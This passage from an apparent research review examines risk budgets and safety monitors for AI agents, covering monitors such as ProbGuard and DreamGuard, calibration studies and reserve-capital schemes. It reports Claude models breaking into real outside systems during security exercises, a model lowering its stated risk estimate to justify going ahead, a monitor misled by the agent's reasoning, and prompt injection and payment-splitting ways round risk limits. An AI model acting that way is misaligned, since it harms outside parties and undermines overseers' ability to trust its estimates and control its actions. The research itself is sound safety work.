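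Huemer considers this answer too and finds it unworkable for a court system. If the threshold is 5% and every conviction carries a risk of 0.005%, a million convictions will include about 50 innocent people. The chance of at least one wrongful conviction is practically 100%, so the budget would forbid almost any system of justice. If each juror had a separate budget, the standard of proof would depend on who sat on the jury. A juror who had once convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99% certainty the next time, while a new juror would need only 95%.

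The court example is a good reason not to state a long-term budget as the chance of any failure, since that chance approaches 100% for any agent that works long enough. A budget for the expected number of failures per year, or the per-step allowance that Huang and colleagues gave their truck, avoids this problem because it grows with the amount of work. The juror example is harder to answer, because somebody has to decide whether a budget belongs to one agent, one user or a whole fleet, and when it resets, and those choices determine which actions the agent may take.

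### Is a risk already survived a sunk cost?

A person who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive is making a mistake, since the money is gone either way. A running budget looks like the same mistake made with risk. Imagine two identical cars at the second curve of the racetrack, one of which took the first curve at 70 mph and the other at 100. With a total limit of 10%, the first car may now drive at 90 mph and the second may not, although they face the same road with the same chance of crashing. The objection runs as follows:

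1. A rational choice depends only on what can still happen and how likely it is.
2. A risk that the agent took and survived changes neither.
3. Under a running budget, the choice depends on that risk.
4. So it is irrational to act under a running budget.

The second premise isn't always true. Surviving a step is evidence that the floor is sound, and taking a corner fast may have worn the tyres. But the agent's belief already includes what it has learned about both. These cases give the agent a reason to remember past events, but no reason to keep a tally of past risk.

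A better reply is to question the first premise by considering the whole plan. The faster car could take the first curve at 100 mph only because it planned to slow down for the second. A driver who abandons that plan after getting safely through the first curve was really following a plan with a 19% risk, not 10%. Philosophers call sticking to such a plan "resolute choice" when the agent would prefer a different option if it planned afresh.

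An agent that can't be resolute ends up with a slower lap than one that can. If it foresees that it will take the second curve at 90 mph whatever happened before, it has to take the first at 70 to keep the total risk within 10%. But resolution doesn't make the second curve more dangerous for one car than for the other, so someone who accepts the first premise can still insist that the driver should now speed up.

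An agent with a fixed penalty for failure never faces this conflict. Whether driving at 90 mph is worth a 10% chance of a crash doesn't depend on what the car did before. Tarsney's view that each choice should be judged on its own fits the objection for the same reason. The objection therefore succeeds against the running budget as an account of how an agent should pursue its own goals.

Most risk budgets have another purpose, which is to make a promise to outsiders. For example, an operator may promise a regulator or the neighbours that a truck has at most a 1% chance of a collision over a whole task. Risk the truck has already taken counts against that promise even if it caused no damage, just as last month's emissions count against a factory's annual permit. The promise still has arbitrary cutoffs. Under a daily limit, a drone may refuse a shortcut just before midnight and take it a few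 minutes later. People accept such cutoffs in permits and speed limits because a rule that outsiders can check is worth some inconsistency.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

A penalty or limit on risk reflects someone's attitude to risk, and an agent that acts for others needs a source for that attitude. Most people are at least moderately cautious, but their attitudes vary widely. One approach treats the agent as a proxy that copies its user's attitude, as a good financial adviser would. Another treats it as an off-the-shelf tool, whose developers fix its attitude or keep it within a narrow range so that it tends to produce good results.

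The proxy approach respects the user's judgement, which matters most when the user alone bears the loss. But it also makes a reckless user's agent reckless. If such an agent does something that neither the user nor the developer intended or foresaw, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible.

Copying someone's attitude to risk is also difficult in practice. Research in behavioural economics suggests that people's actual behaviour reveals more about their attitude than their hypothetical choices do, and that their general descriptions of themselves are more reliable than their choices between lotteries. Yet developers commonly use choices between options to train models on human preferences. With information this coarse, sorting users into a few predefined risk classes may work better than trying to learn each person's exact attitude.

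When an agent's actions put other people at risk, it should not copy the user's attitude to risk. The bridge owner who would wait until damage is 60% likely before acting is rational but gives too little weight to harm to others. A reasonable division would let users choose how much of their own money or time to risk, while developers or regulators limit the risk to everyone else.

Even a perfect copy of the user's values may not be enough, because failure can affect the agent and the user differently. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that have to stop when a resource runs out. The model is called a survival bandit, after the slot machines used as the standard model of repeated choice. The resource is a stock of points, not a risk budget. Rewards add to it, losses reduce it, and at zero the agent can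 earn nothing more. Since the stock can't go below zero, the agent doesn't bear the part of a loss that exceeds what it has left.

Their example is an AI assistant whose stock is the user's patience. It has 10 points and one reply left, and it can choose among three kinds of reply. The last column caps losses at those 10 points.

| Reply | Possible outcomes | True average | Average for the agent |
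|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, who bears the whole loss. The agent picks the very detailed one because a loss of 100 reduces its total reward no more than a loss of 10 does. By the same calculation, it would choose that answer on its last reply whenever it had fewer than 50 points. The agent gambles because it maximises its total reward and its losses are capped, not because anyone gave it a preference for risk.

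The effect reverses when many replies remain. An agent with few points then has many future replies to lose, so it asks for more detail and builds up points before it risks a real answer. An agent with plenty of points gives the answer with the best true average. The same agent can look reckless, timid or sensible, depending on its reserves and how far ahead it plans.

Designers can't correct the recklessness with heavier penalties. If they raise the loss from 100 to 10,000, the agent with 10 points still counts it as 10. They have to make a safe alternative more attractive. In the example, asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9 points instead of 1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that designers can rule out a particular bad outcome in this way if some pair of actions has no outcomes in common, but they warn that many problems have no such pair. Longer planning horizons also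 help, but they make the agent more cautious. The model assumes a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly, so it shows which incentives exist but not how strongly a real system would respond to them.

Whether a risk budget creates the same incentive depends on when deductions are made. If overseers reduce the budget only after something has gone wrong, and shut the agent down when nothing is left, an agent with little budget remaining has little reason to avoid one large gamble. A planner that subtracts risk before acting, as the truck's does, has no such incentive, because a nearly empty budget leaves it with only the safest options.

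## Which assumptions fail for general-purpose AI agents in software?

A planner can subtract an action's risk from its budget before acting only if it can estimate that risk. The planners described so far rely on designers who know which failures to avoid, what each action does and how far to trust the sensors. The designers also assume that hazards don't adapt to the machine and that the machine has a safe way to stop. A general-purpose agent in software usually starts without any of these advantages. Such an agent runs on a large language model, a program trained mainly to predict text. The model reads a user's request, chooses an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result, and chooses again.

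### No complete list of failures

Engineers can list the main hazards for a truck or a cave robot, but nobody can list every way that an agent with access to a company's files and accounts might delete or publish data, spend money or break a service that customers rely on.

Some failures also consist entirely of steps that look harmless. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step is routine, but together they expose confidential data. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, which may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold.

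The usual substitute is a partial list. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) names six ways in which groups of agents inside one organisation can fail, such as reinforcing one another's errors, but leaves each organisation to judge how serious each failure would be. Marín and Chaudhary list three kinds of risk that a check on single actions misses: drifting behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups of people, and harmful sequences of actions. They conjecture that this list is complete but leave room for more entries. A budget based on a partial list limits only the failures on it, so an agent could keep to a 1% limit on deleting customer data and still email the data to the wrong person.

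### Predicting behaviour by counting

A drone's designers can calculate how far a gust will push it. No equation gives the next action of a language model, or the effect of that action on a company's systems. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, replace the missing model with counts from recorded runs:

1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts mark the unsafe ones.
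2. The software records many runs and counts how often each state follows another. It adds one to the count of every transition that is physically possible, so an event missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.
3. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the chance that it will never reach an unsafe state. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

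In one example, the robot was in the kitchen 184 times with the stove off, and it turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, a probability of about 17%.

The monitor was tested on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using 30 recorded runs per task.

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below 50% predicted safety | 21.4% | 41.1% |
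| Stops the agent below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

A 90% threshold tolerates a predicted risk of 10%, but an agent that received warnings still ended in an unsafe state 14% of the time, partly because it could ignore them. Stopping the agent was far safer, but it then finished only one task in ten.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also applied the monitor to a driving simulator. At a 30% threshold, it raised no false alarms, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. At a 70% threshold, the longest average warning time was almost 39 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run.

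Thirty runs are too few to guarantee that the predicted probabilities are accurate. To be 95% sure that they are within 10 percentage points of the truth, the household models would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. Even that would not support a 1% risk budget, because the true risk could be 10% when the predicted risk is zero. The number of possible states also doubles with every added fact, so 5 facts give 32 states and 20 give about a million. An agent in a kitchen needs to track only a few facts, but one with access to a whole company's software might need to track thousands.

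The counts also leave out how the agent reached its current state. A stove that a user has just asked the robot to switch off is less dangerous than one everyone has forgotten about, but the monitor gives both cases the same risk unless the experts included that difference.

### Learning which runs are heading for trouble

DreamGuard converts the text of each step into a list of numbers, so it doesn't need hand-picked facts. It feeds these numbers to a neural network with a fixed-size memory. The network first learns from recorded runs to predict what the agent will observe after a proposed action. It then learns two scores from runs in which people have confirmed the first hazardous step. One score estimates whether the proposed action is itself harmful. The other estimates whether the run is heading for harm. Its training target is highest at the hazardous step and the step before it, and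 decreases for steps further back.

DreamGuard smooths the second score in two ways, with a running average and with an average over recent steps. It combines both averages with the first score so that several weak signals can add up to a strong one. For example, if all three values had full weight and were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the combined score would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. If the combined score is too high, DreamGuard interrupts the agent before it acts.

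Lin and colleagues trained it on runs from the SafetyDrift collection and tested it on held-out runs from the same collection and on three other benchmarks without changing the thresholds.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a test with as few as 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. The drop on the other benchmarks better indicates performance on unfamiliar work. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened before the hazardous action in only 35% of unsafe runs. In a live test with an agent running on GPT-5.1, it reached a safety rate of 73% and kept 90% of the agent's usefulness. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, while some guards that call a large language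 model took more than five seconds.

The memory is essential. Without it, DreamGuard caught every unsafe run on ASSE-Security but also interrupted 74% of the safe ones.

Neither of DreamGuard's scores can serve as a risk budget. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs only, to limit how often the guard interrupts harmless work, so nothing limits how many hazards it misses. The accumulated score also decays as new steps come in, whereas risk the agent has already taken should stay counted against a budget. DreamGuard can flag a run that looks dangerous, but an operator can't use it to work out how much of a 1% limit the agent has used.

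### What stays hidden in software

The cave rover's sensor was right 80% of the time, and its planner could use that number in Bayes' rule. A software agent usually reads a file without error, but is uncertain whether another program depends on it, whether the user would want it changed, and whether it belongs to a real system or a test copy, as with the database that was live with probability 0.1. Nobody has measured how often a folder labelled "test" contains live data, so the agent has no comparable number to use.

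*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a hidden dependency. An agent tried and failed to fix a bug in a library catalogue by adding one field to a list. A second agent reviewed the change and put its chance of being correct at 85%. Another reviewer, told to look for faults, noticed that a different part of the program would still leave the field out, and put the chance at 25%.

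An agent may also be unable to observe whether it has permission to act or whether its actions have real consequences. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

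### Evidence that didn't change the belief

A model in that position has good reason to start by believing that its surroundings are simulated. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to being in a real system, then makes several independent observations, each four times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. By Bayes' rule, four such observations raise the probability to 72%, and eight raise it to 99.8%. If the model instead interprets every observation as a sign of a very realistic simulation, the probability stays at 1% no matter how many observations it makes.

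Claude Mythos 5 came close to doing this. During the incident, it clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task. A convincing simulation would also look real piece by piece, so the 79% doesn't prove that each piece was decisive. But the model never ran a systematic test to find out whether the systems were real.

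The model also revised its stated probability in favor of its plan. In a rerun, the researchers paused the model and asked how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when they asked why it was going ahead anyway. A 2% limit like the one in the database example would forbid the action at 5% but might permit it at the lower figure. Across many exchanges like this, the model went back to claiming certainty 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled down its actions 7% of the time. An agent that supplies the estimates for its own risk budget could get around the limit in the same way, even without intending to deceive.

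A more accurate belief alone would not have reliably stopped the model. At one decision point, adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the action about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original plan every time. Anthropic therefore describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. A risk limit enforced by separate software could address the recklessness, but it would still need a sound estimate of the probability that the system is real.

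Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack, because the company was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

These figures come from the developer's analysis, which relied heavily on language models to classify the results, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Each time, the later models first stated that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

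### How well agents predict their own success

An agent without a model of the world might still estimate its own chance of error. Such estimates are useful in a budget only if they are calibrated, meaning that tasks with a stated 90% chance of success succeed about 90% of the time.

Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, another agent running on the same model examined the result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

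| Model | Actual success | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, a budget based on these estimates would record a 27% chance of failure when the real chance was 65%. A constant correction would not fix this, because the estimates barely separated successes from failures. Given one random success and one random failure, GPT-5.2-Codex assigned the success a higher estimated chance of success about 58% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

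Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced how often it gave failed work at least a 70% chance of success, from 72% of failures to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad work, so the instruction did not help tell them apart. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad work, but the sample was too small to be sure. A second opinion from a different model is also weak evidence. When the three models predicted in advance whether an attempt would succeed, they agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

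Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found overconfidence in every model they tested. In long programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. By contrast, the mid-task estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point. However, they fell by similar amounts whether or not the attempt succeeded.

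Training may help agents judge whether they will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent's confidence at each step against the final outcome of the task, as ConstrainedZero does with its network, and reports that a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models when to solve a problem and when to seek help. They caution that the training can change the ability the model is learning to judge.

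All these studies measure the chance that an agent fails at a task, which differs from the chance that it does damage. An agent can fail to fix a bug without harming anything, or expose private data while completing its task. Accurate predictions of success would therefore not be enough for a risk budget.

### Whether choices follow the stakes

An agent should also require more confidence when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

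Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 and found that models kept answering almost every question. They then used a simple outside rule to decide whether to answer, comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this reduced GPT-5-mini's average loss from 54% of the penalty to 9%. Some loss remained because some of the confident answers were wrong.

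Barkan and colleagues reached a more favourable result. They offered models a series of programming jobs that earned $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the models' choices were roughly rational given their inflated estimates of their chances of success. But the stakes never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have become more careful if a failure had cost $100.

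There is better evidence that models can use their confidence at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that they could decline to answer. The models declined more often when they were less confident, and they could follow an instruction to answer only above a given level of confidence. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening the internal signals associated with confidence made the model decline less often, and weakening them made it decline more often. But following a stated threshold is easier than working out the right one from the stakes, and a multiple-choice question is much simpler than a long task with real consequences.

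In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied the choice between acting and asking a person. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and looked for the accuracy at which each model asked half the time. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, while Llama 3.3 70B tended to ask even when the prediction was almost certain to be right. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore change its risk limit without noticing.

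Stating the costs and letting the model reason at greater length raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation raised its share to nearly 100%, even on a type of task that was not in its training. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the share fell to about 84%, and the model used a made-up figure instead. The training had taught it to apply a limit correctly but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong.

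The models in these experiments date from early 2026 or earlier. More capable models have since replaced many of them, so developers would have to repeat the measurements for any model they use.

### Hazards that adapt to the agent

A software agent can face attackers who search for its weak points, unlike the wind that a drone's planner has to handle. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a guard wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000. That is a good record against accidents, but an attacker who can try 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The conformal prediction guarantees described earlier don't apply, because they assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The attacks in benchmarks such as AgentDojo don't adapt to DreamGuard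 in particular, so DreamGuard's catch rates may overstate how well it would stop a determined attacker.

Marín and Chaudhary propose that automatic controls should only ever tighten an agent's limits, so that an attacker cannot gradually loosen them. But an attacker who triggers enough alarms could stop the agent. Their system allows an action only if an estimate of the agent's ability exceeds an estimate of unobserved risk by some margin. These estimates are scores that combine several statistical tests, not probabilities of failure, so a planner could not subtract them from a risk budget. The proposal is theoretical, and Marín and Chaudhary leave experiments to later work.

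The agent can also influence the risk estimate. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught it. A monitor might do better if it judged the evidence without reading the agent's interpretation, as the fresh copies of Mythos 5 did.

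### When stopping does harm

The truck's planner could always fall back on its brakes. A program is just as easy to stop, but stopping it may not be safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies, and a household robot that stops in the garden leaves the stove on. Marín and Chaudhary's proof that their controller never runs out of permitted actions relies on always permitting an emergency stop, and it doesn't show that stopping is harmless.

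The agent also has to be willing to stop. In another incident in Anthropic's assessment, the computer that an internal research model was supposed to attack shut down automatically mid-exercise. The model had no way to end the task, so it looked for its target elsewhere and broke into unrelated systems. The researchers reran parts of the exercise and told the model it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the rerun began at the moment the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When it began later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permitting an exit is therefore an easy safeguard to add, and it worked best before the agent had committed to another plan.

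### Copying, undoing and asking

Unlike most robots, a software agent can often try a change on a copy of the system and see what breaks, which partly makes up for not having a model of what its actions do. Copies also make large tests practical. By the 3/p rule given earlier, checking a 0.1% limit takes 3,000 runs without a failure. At 15 minutes each, about the length of the longest programming runs by Kaddour and colleagues, that is 750 hours of work. Running 100 copies at once would cut this to seven and a half hours, whereas a truck company would need 100 trucks to run as many tests in parallel.

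Such a test covers only what the copy reproduces. No customers depend on a copied database, so deleting it causes no outage. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. Agents also work on both copies and live systems, so heavy use of copies could make them more likely to wrongly assume, as Mythos 5 did, that nothing they touch is real.

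Undoing an action reduces the residual loss, which is what remains after everyone has reversed or compensated for whatever they can. Suppose a deletion has a 10% chance of hitting live data, and restoring a backup works 95% of the time. The chance of permanent loss is then 0.5%. That calculation fails if the deletion also removes the backup, as happened at PocketOS. Even a successful restore doesn't undo an outage. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. An agent can often choose a reversible version of an action, for instance by renaming a database and deleting it a month later if nothing has stopped working.

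Asking the user reveals what they want and have authorised, which no copy contains. It also takes their time, and someone who receives fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading them. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) works out when an agent should hand a task to another agent. The agent updates its estimate of success as it works, and hands the task over once continuing has a higher expected loss than deferring. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from imperfect estimates has a limit, which depends on how well calibrated the estimates are. The worst case is an agent that is confident and wrong, because it never asks for help.

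A person can share the agent's mistake, too. The people who ran the security exercises also believed that the models had no internet access, so they might have given the wrong answer to a simple question. A list of the evidence could have prompted them to check. Designers can require approval for certain actions, such as deleting anything the agent didn't create, however confident the agent is. That rule would have covered the PocketOS deletion if software outside the agent had enforced it.

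## What happens when software agents are given risk budgets?

In 2026 researchers began to give language-model agents running risk budgets, with separate software that refuses an action when too little of the budget is left. Nobody can yet calculate such an agent's execution risk, so the budgets instead track danger scores, reserve capital, or an estimate of the money an action could permanently lose. What a budget can guarantee depends on which of these it tracks.

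### A budget of danger scores

Pan and colleagues call their method Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety (TAS). It gives an agent 20 units of risk for a whole task and checks each proposed action as follows:

1. Sample 200 versions of what the agent might output if it took the action.
2. Score each version. Fixed rules look at the tool's name, at any personal data in the request, and at whether anything leaves the company. The language model GPT-5-mini adds its own rating.
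3. Average the worst 5% of the scores.
4. Compare that average with the remaining budget. If it fits, let the agent act and subtract the score of what it did. If it doesn't, reject the action and let the agent propose another. After three failed retries, end the task with a standard safe reply.

The rules start from a base of 0.5 for a low-risk action, 2 for medium, 6 for high and 12 for critical. They multiply it by 0.8 if the action only reads data and by 2.2 if it is irreversible. By the rules alone, reading a file uses 0.4 units of the budget and a high-risk deletion uses 13.2. An agent could delete one file but not a second, or read 50 files before its budget ran out. GPT-5-mini's rating also changes the final score, so these figures are only rough.

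Pan and colleagues tested TAS on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. A direct attack puts malicious instructions in the user's request, and an indirect one hides them in a tool's output. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Direct, no defence | Direct, TAS | Indirect, no defence | Indirect, TAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75 | 43.50 | 45.50 | 13.95 |
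| Qwen2-72B | 94.50 | 48.35 | 23.75 | 17.05 |
| GPT-4o | 55.50 | 40.35 | 62.00 | 45.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.80 | 48.40 | 63.15 | 42.25 |

Without an attack, the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The improvement over simpler defences was smallest on GPT-5.2, which matters most because it is the newest of the four models. On that model, a warning in the prompt alone cut the success rate of direct attacks to 53.85%.

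TAS did better on two other benchmarks. On AgentDojo, it cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9% and on GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4%. On Agent-SafetyBench, it raised GPT-5.2's safety score from 0.625 to 0.908, compared with 0.808 for the best competing defence. TAS needed 2.34 times as much computing as an agent with no defence, mostly for the sampling.

These results support looking at the worst cases. When Pan and colleagues used the average of all the scores instead, direct attacks on Llama3-70B succeeded 69.75% of the time. The evidence for keeping a running total is weaker. Removing the budget returned the attack success rate to 87.75%, the same as with no defence, but doing so also removed all blocking. None of the comparisons tests the shared budget against a fresh 20 units for every step, which would have been fairer.

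It is also unclear how often TAS blocks harmless work. Pan and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 36.7% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but an agent with no defence, which can't block anything, has a rate of 43.3% by the same measure. Both figures equal the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete.

### Why a score is not a probability

Pan and colleagues chose a budget of 20 units because it balanced safety and usefulness well in their tests. Under that budget, direct attacks still succeeded 40% to 48% of the time. The units do not correspond to any probability of failure, so although cutting the budget to 10 would make an agent more careful, nobody could say how much the chance of harm would fall. Finding out would require recording many steps at each score and counting how many did damage.

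The 200 samples don't provide this information, because they come from the language model and show only how its output might vary. In the database example, all 200 versions of the command might delete the same database without showing whether customers were using it. GPT-5-mini might detect a clue in the context, but the score would then depend on one model's judgement. Pan and colleagues changed 10% of the scores at random and found that successful attacks rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%. Random errors tend to cancel out over many samples, but a mistake that GPT-5-mini makes about every version of the same command would not.

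Other researchers do turn scores into probabilities. *CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate phone apps, carries out an action only if the action's risk score is below a threshold. The threshold is meant to limit the expected share of steps that are both harmful and carried out. If 3% of proposed steps are harmful and the threshold stops two thirds of those harmful steps, that share is 1%. But the limit applies to each step, so at 1% per step, Boole's inequality guarantees only that the chance of harm over a 50-step task is at most 50%.

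Harm can also be concentrated in a few places even when the average is low. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) examines limits on the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, only 2.9% of all fields broke the rules, which was within the overall limit of 10%, but these included every field that an attacker had targeted. A separate limit for each type of field eliminated violations in the targeted fields.

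Researchers sometimes use the term "risk budget" for a limit on each action rather than a running total. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, gives an agent four budgets, for tool calls, text, time and risk. The agent's use of the first three adds up over the task. The risk budget limits the probability that a write action breaks a rule, and the full limit applies again to the next action.

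### Charging actions against reserve capital

An insurer sets money aside for each policy it sells and stops selling when its capital is fully committed. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, applies this to software agents. Before an action, the agent makes a deliberately high estimate, called a reserve, of how much more the action could lose than a fixed harmless alternative. If the action is deleting a database table, for example, the alternative is writing the proposal in a log.

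If the reserve fits within the remaining capital, the software deducts it and issues a permit for that one action. The agent never holds the passwords. If the database has changed since the estimate, the permit is void and the software estimates again. If the reserve doesn't fit, the software carries out the harmless alternative or asks a person. Capital stays deducted even if an action turns out well, as in the truck's running budget.

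The guarantee extends risk allocation to software agents. Suppose the reserve for action i is too low with probability at most α_i, and all the α_i add up to α. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any reserve is too low is at most α. If none is too low, every loss is within its reserve, and the total loss is within the capital because the reserves add up to no more than that. With capital of $10,000, an α of 5% and 100 actions, the chance of losing more than $10,000 in total is at most 5%.

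This is a bound on losses, which TAS lacks, but it depends entirely on the reserves being high enough. With equal shares, each reserve would have to be high enough with probability 99.95%. That takes about 2,000 past examples of comparable actions, by the earlier sample-size formula for conformal prediction. Chen assumes that the reserves are this reliable and leaves checking this on fresh data to later work.

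Chen tried the method in four environments and asked how much capital it took to release half of the agents' authority, meaning half of their proposed actions, weighted by seriousness.

| Environment | Data | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Online shop | 30 recorded runs | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded runs | 6,457 |

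The most demanding environment needed 22 times as much capital as the least demanding. Chen attributes the ranking to how hard the worst actions in each environment are to undo. A shop can usually correct a wrong order, but a deleted database table can't be recovered without a backup.

In the database environment, the method allowed an action only if the agent's capital covered the charge for it, and could not determine whether a particular table was safe to delete. With capital of up to 5,500, the software allowed no actions that carry a charge, and there were no losses. At 6,250 it allowed some updates, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500 the agent had enough capital to delete a table. It did so in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 when nothing restricted the agent.

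A live test with a real database had the same result. Three models had to remove a table that looked unused but wasn't. Deleting it required a reserve of about 6,400. With capital of 500, no model could delete the table, which alone explains the perfect record at that level. With 6,500, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini deleted it in all five runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in two of five. Each deletion lost $1,350, well within the reserve, so the guarantee held every time, but an operator who sets aside 6,500 is in effect accepting the loss of the table.

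### Splitting one action into cheap ones

Any schedule of risk charges gives an agent, or someone who has hijacked it, a reason to look for a way to do the same thing with a smaller charge. Chen tested several such workarounds. Small payments carried no charge, so ten $50 coupons used none of the risk budget, while a single $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, which exceeded the budget of 500.

The repair is to charge for the running total. If a customer has received E dollars so far, the total charge is

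1.5 × max(0, E − 50)

The first coupon is still free and the other nine cost 75 each, for the same total of 675. Chen proves in a companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), that a charge of this kind comes to the same total however an agent divides the payment. A budget of 500 would still let seven coupons through, so the software also has to price the whole group before releasing the first.

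The proof covers only payments that the software recognises as belonging together, so ten customer accounts secretly owned by one person would each start from zero. The software must also recognise an action whatever tool the agent uses. When a test command to delete a table went through a general-purpose tool, the first version of the software counted 230 against the risk budget instead of 1,000 and let the command run. Chen fixed this by translating such commands before assigning their risk values, but the translation covers only the patterns in the test, and the list of risk values cannot be complete without a complete list of failures.

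### Fifty buyers and one price alert

All these accounts belong to a single agent. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) considers a company in which 50 agents each buy supplies for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company accepts at most $250,000 of residual loss a day, after cancellations and refunds. When a supplier's price jumps, an alert gives all 50 agents the same good reason to buy at once. Each order is within its own limit, but together the orders may commit the company to far more than anyone approved.

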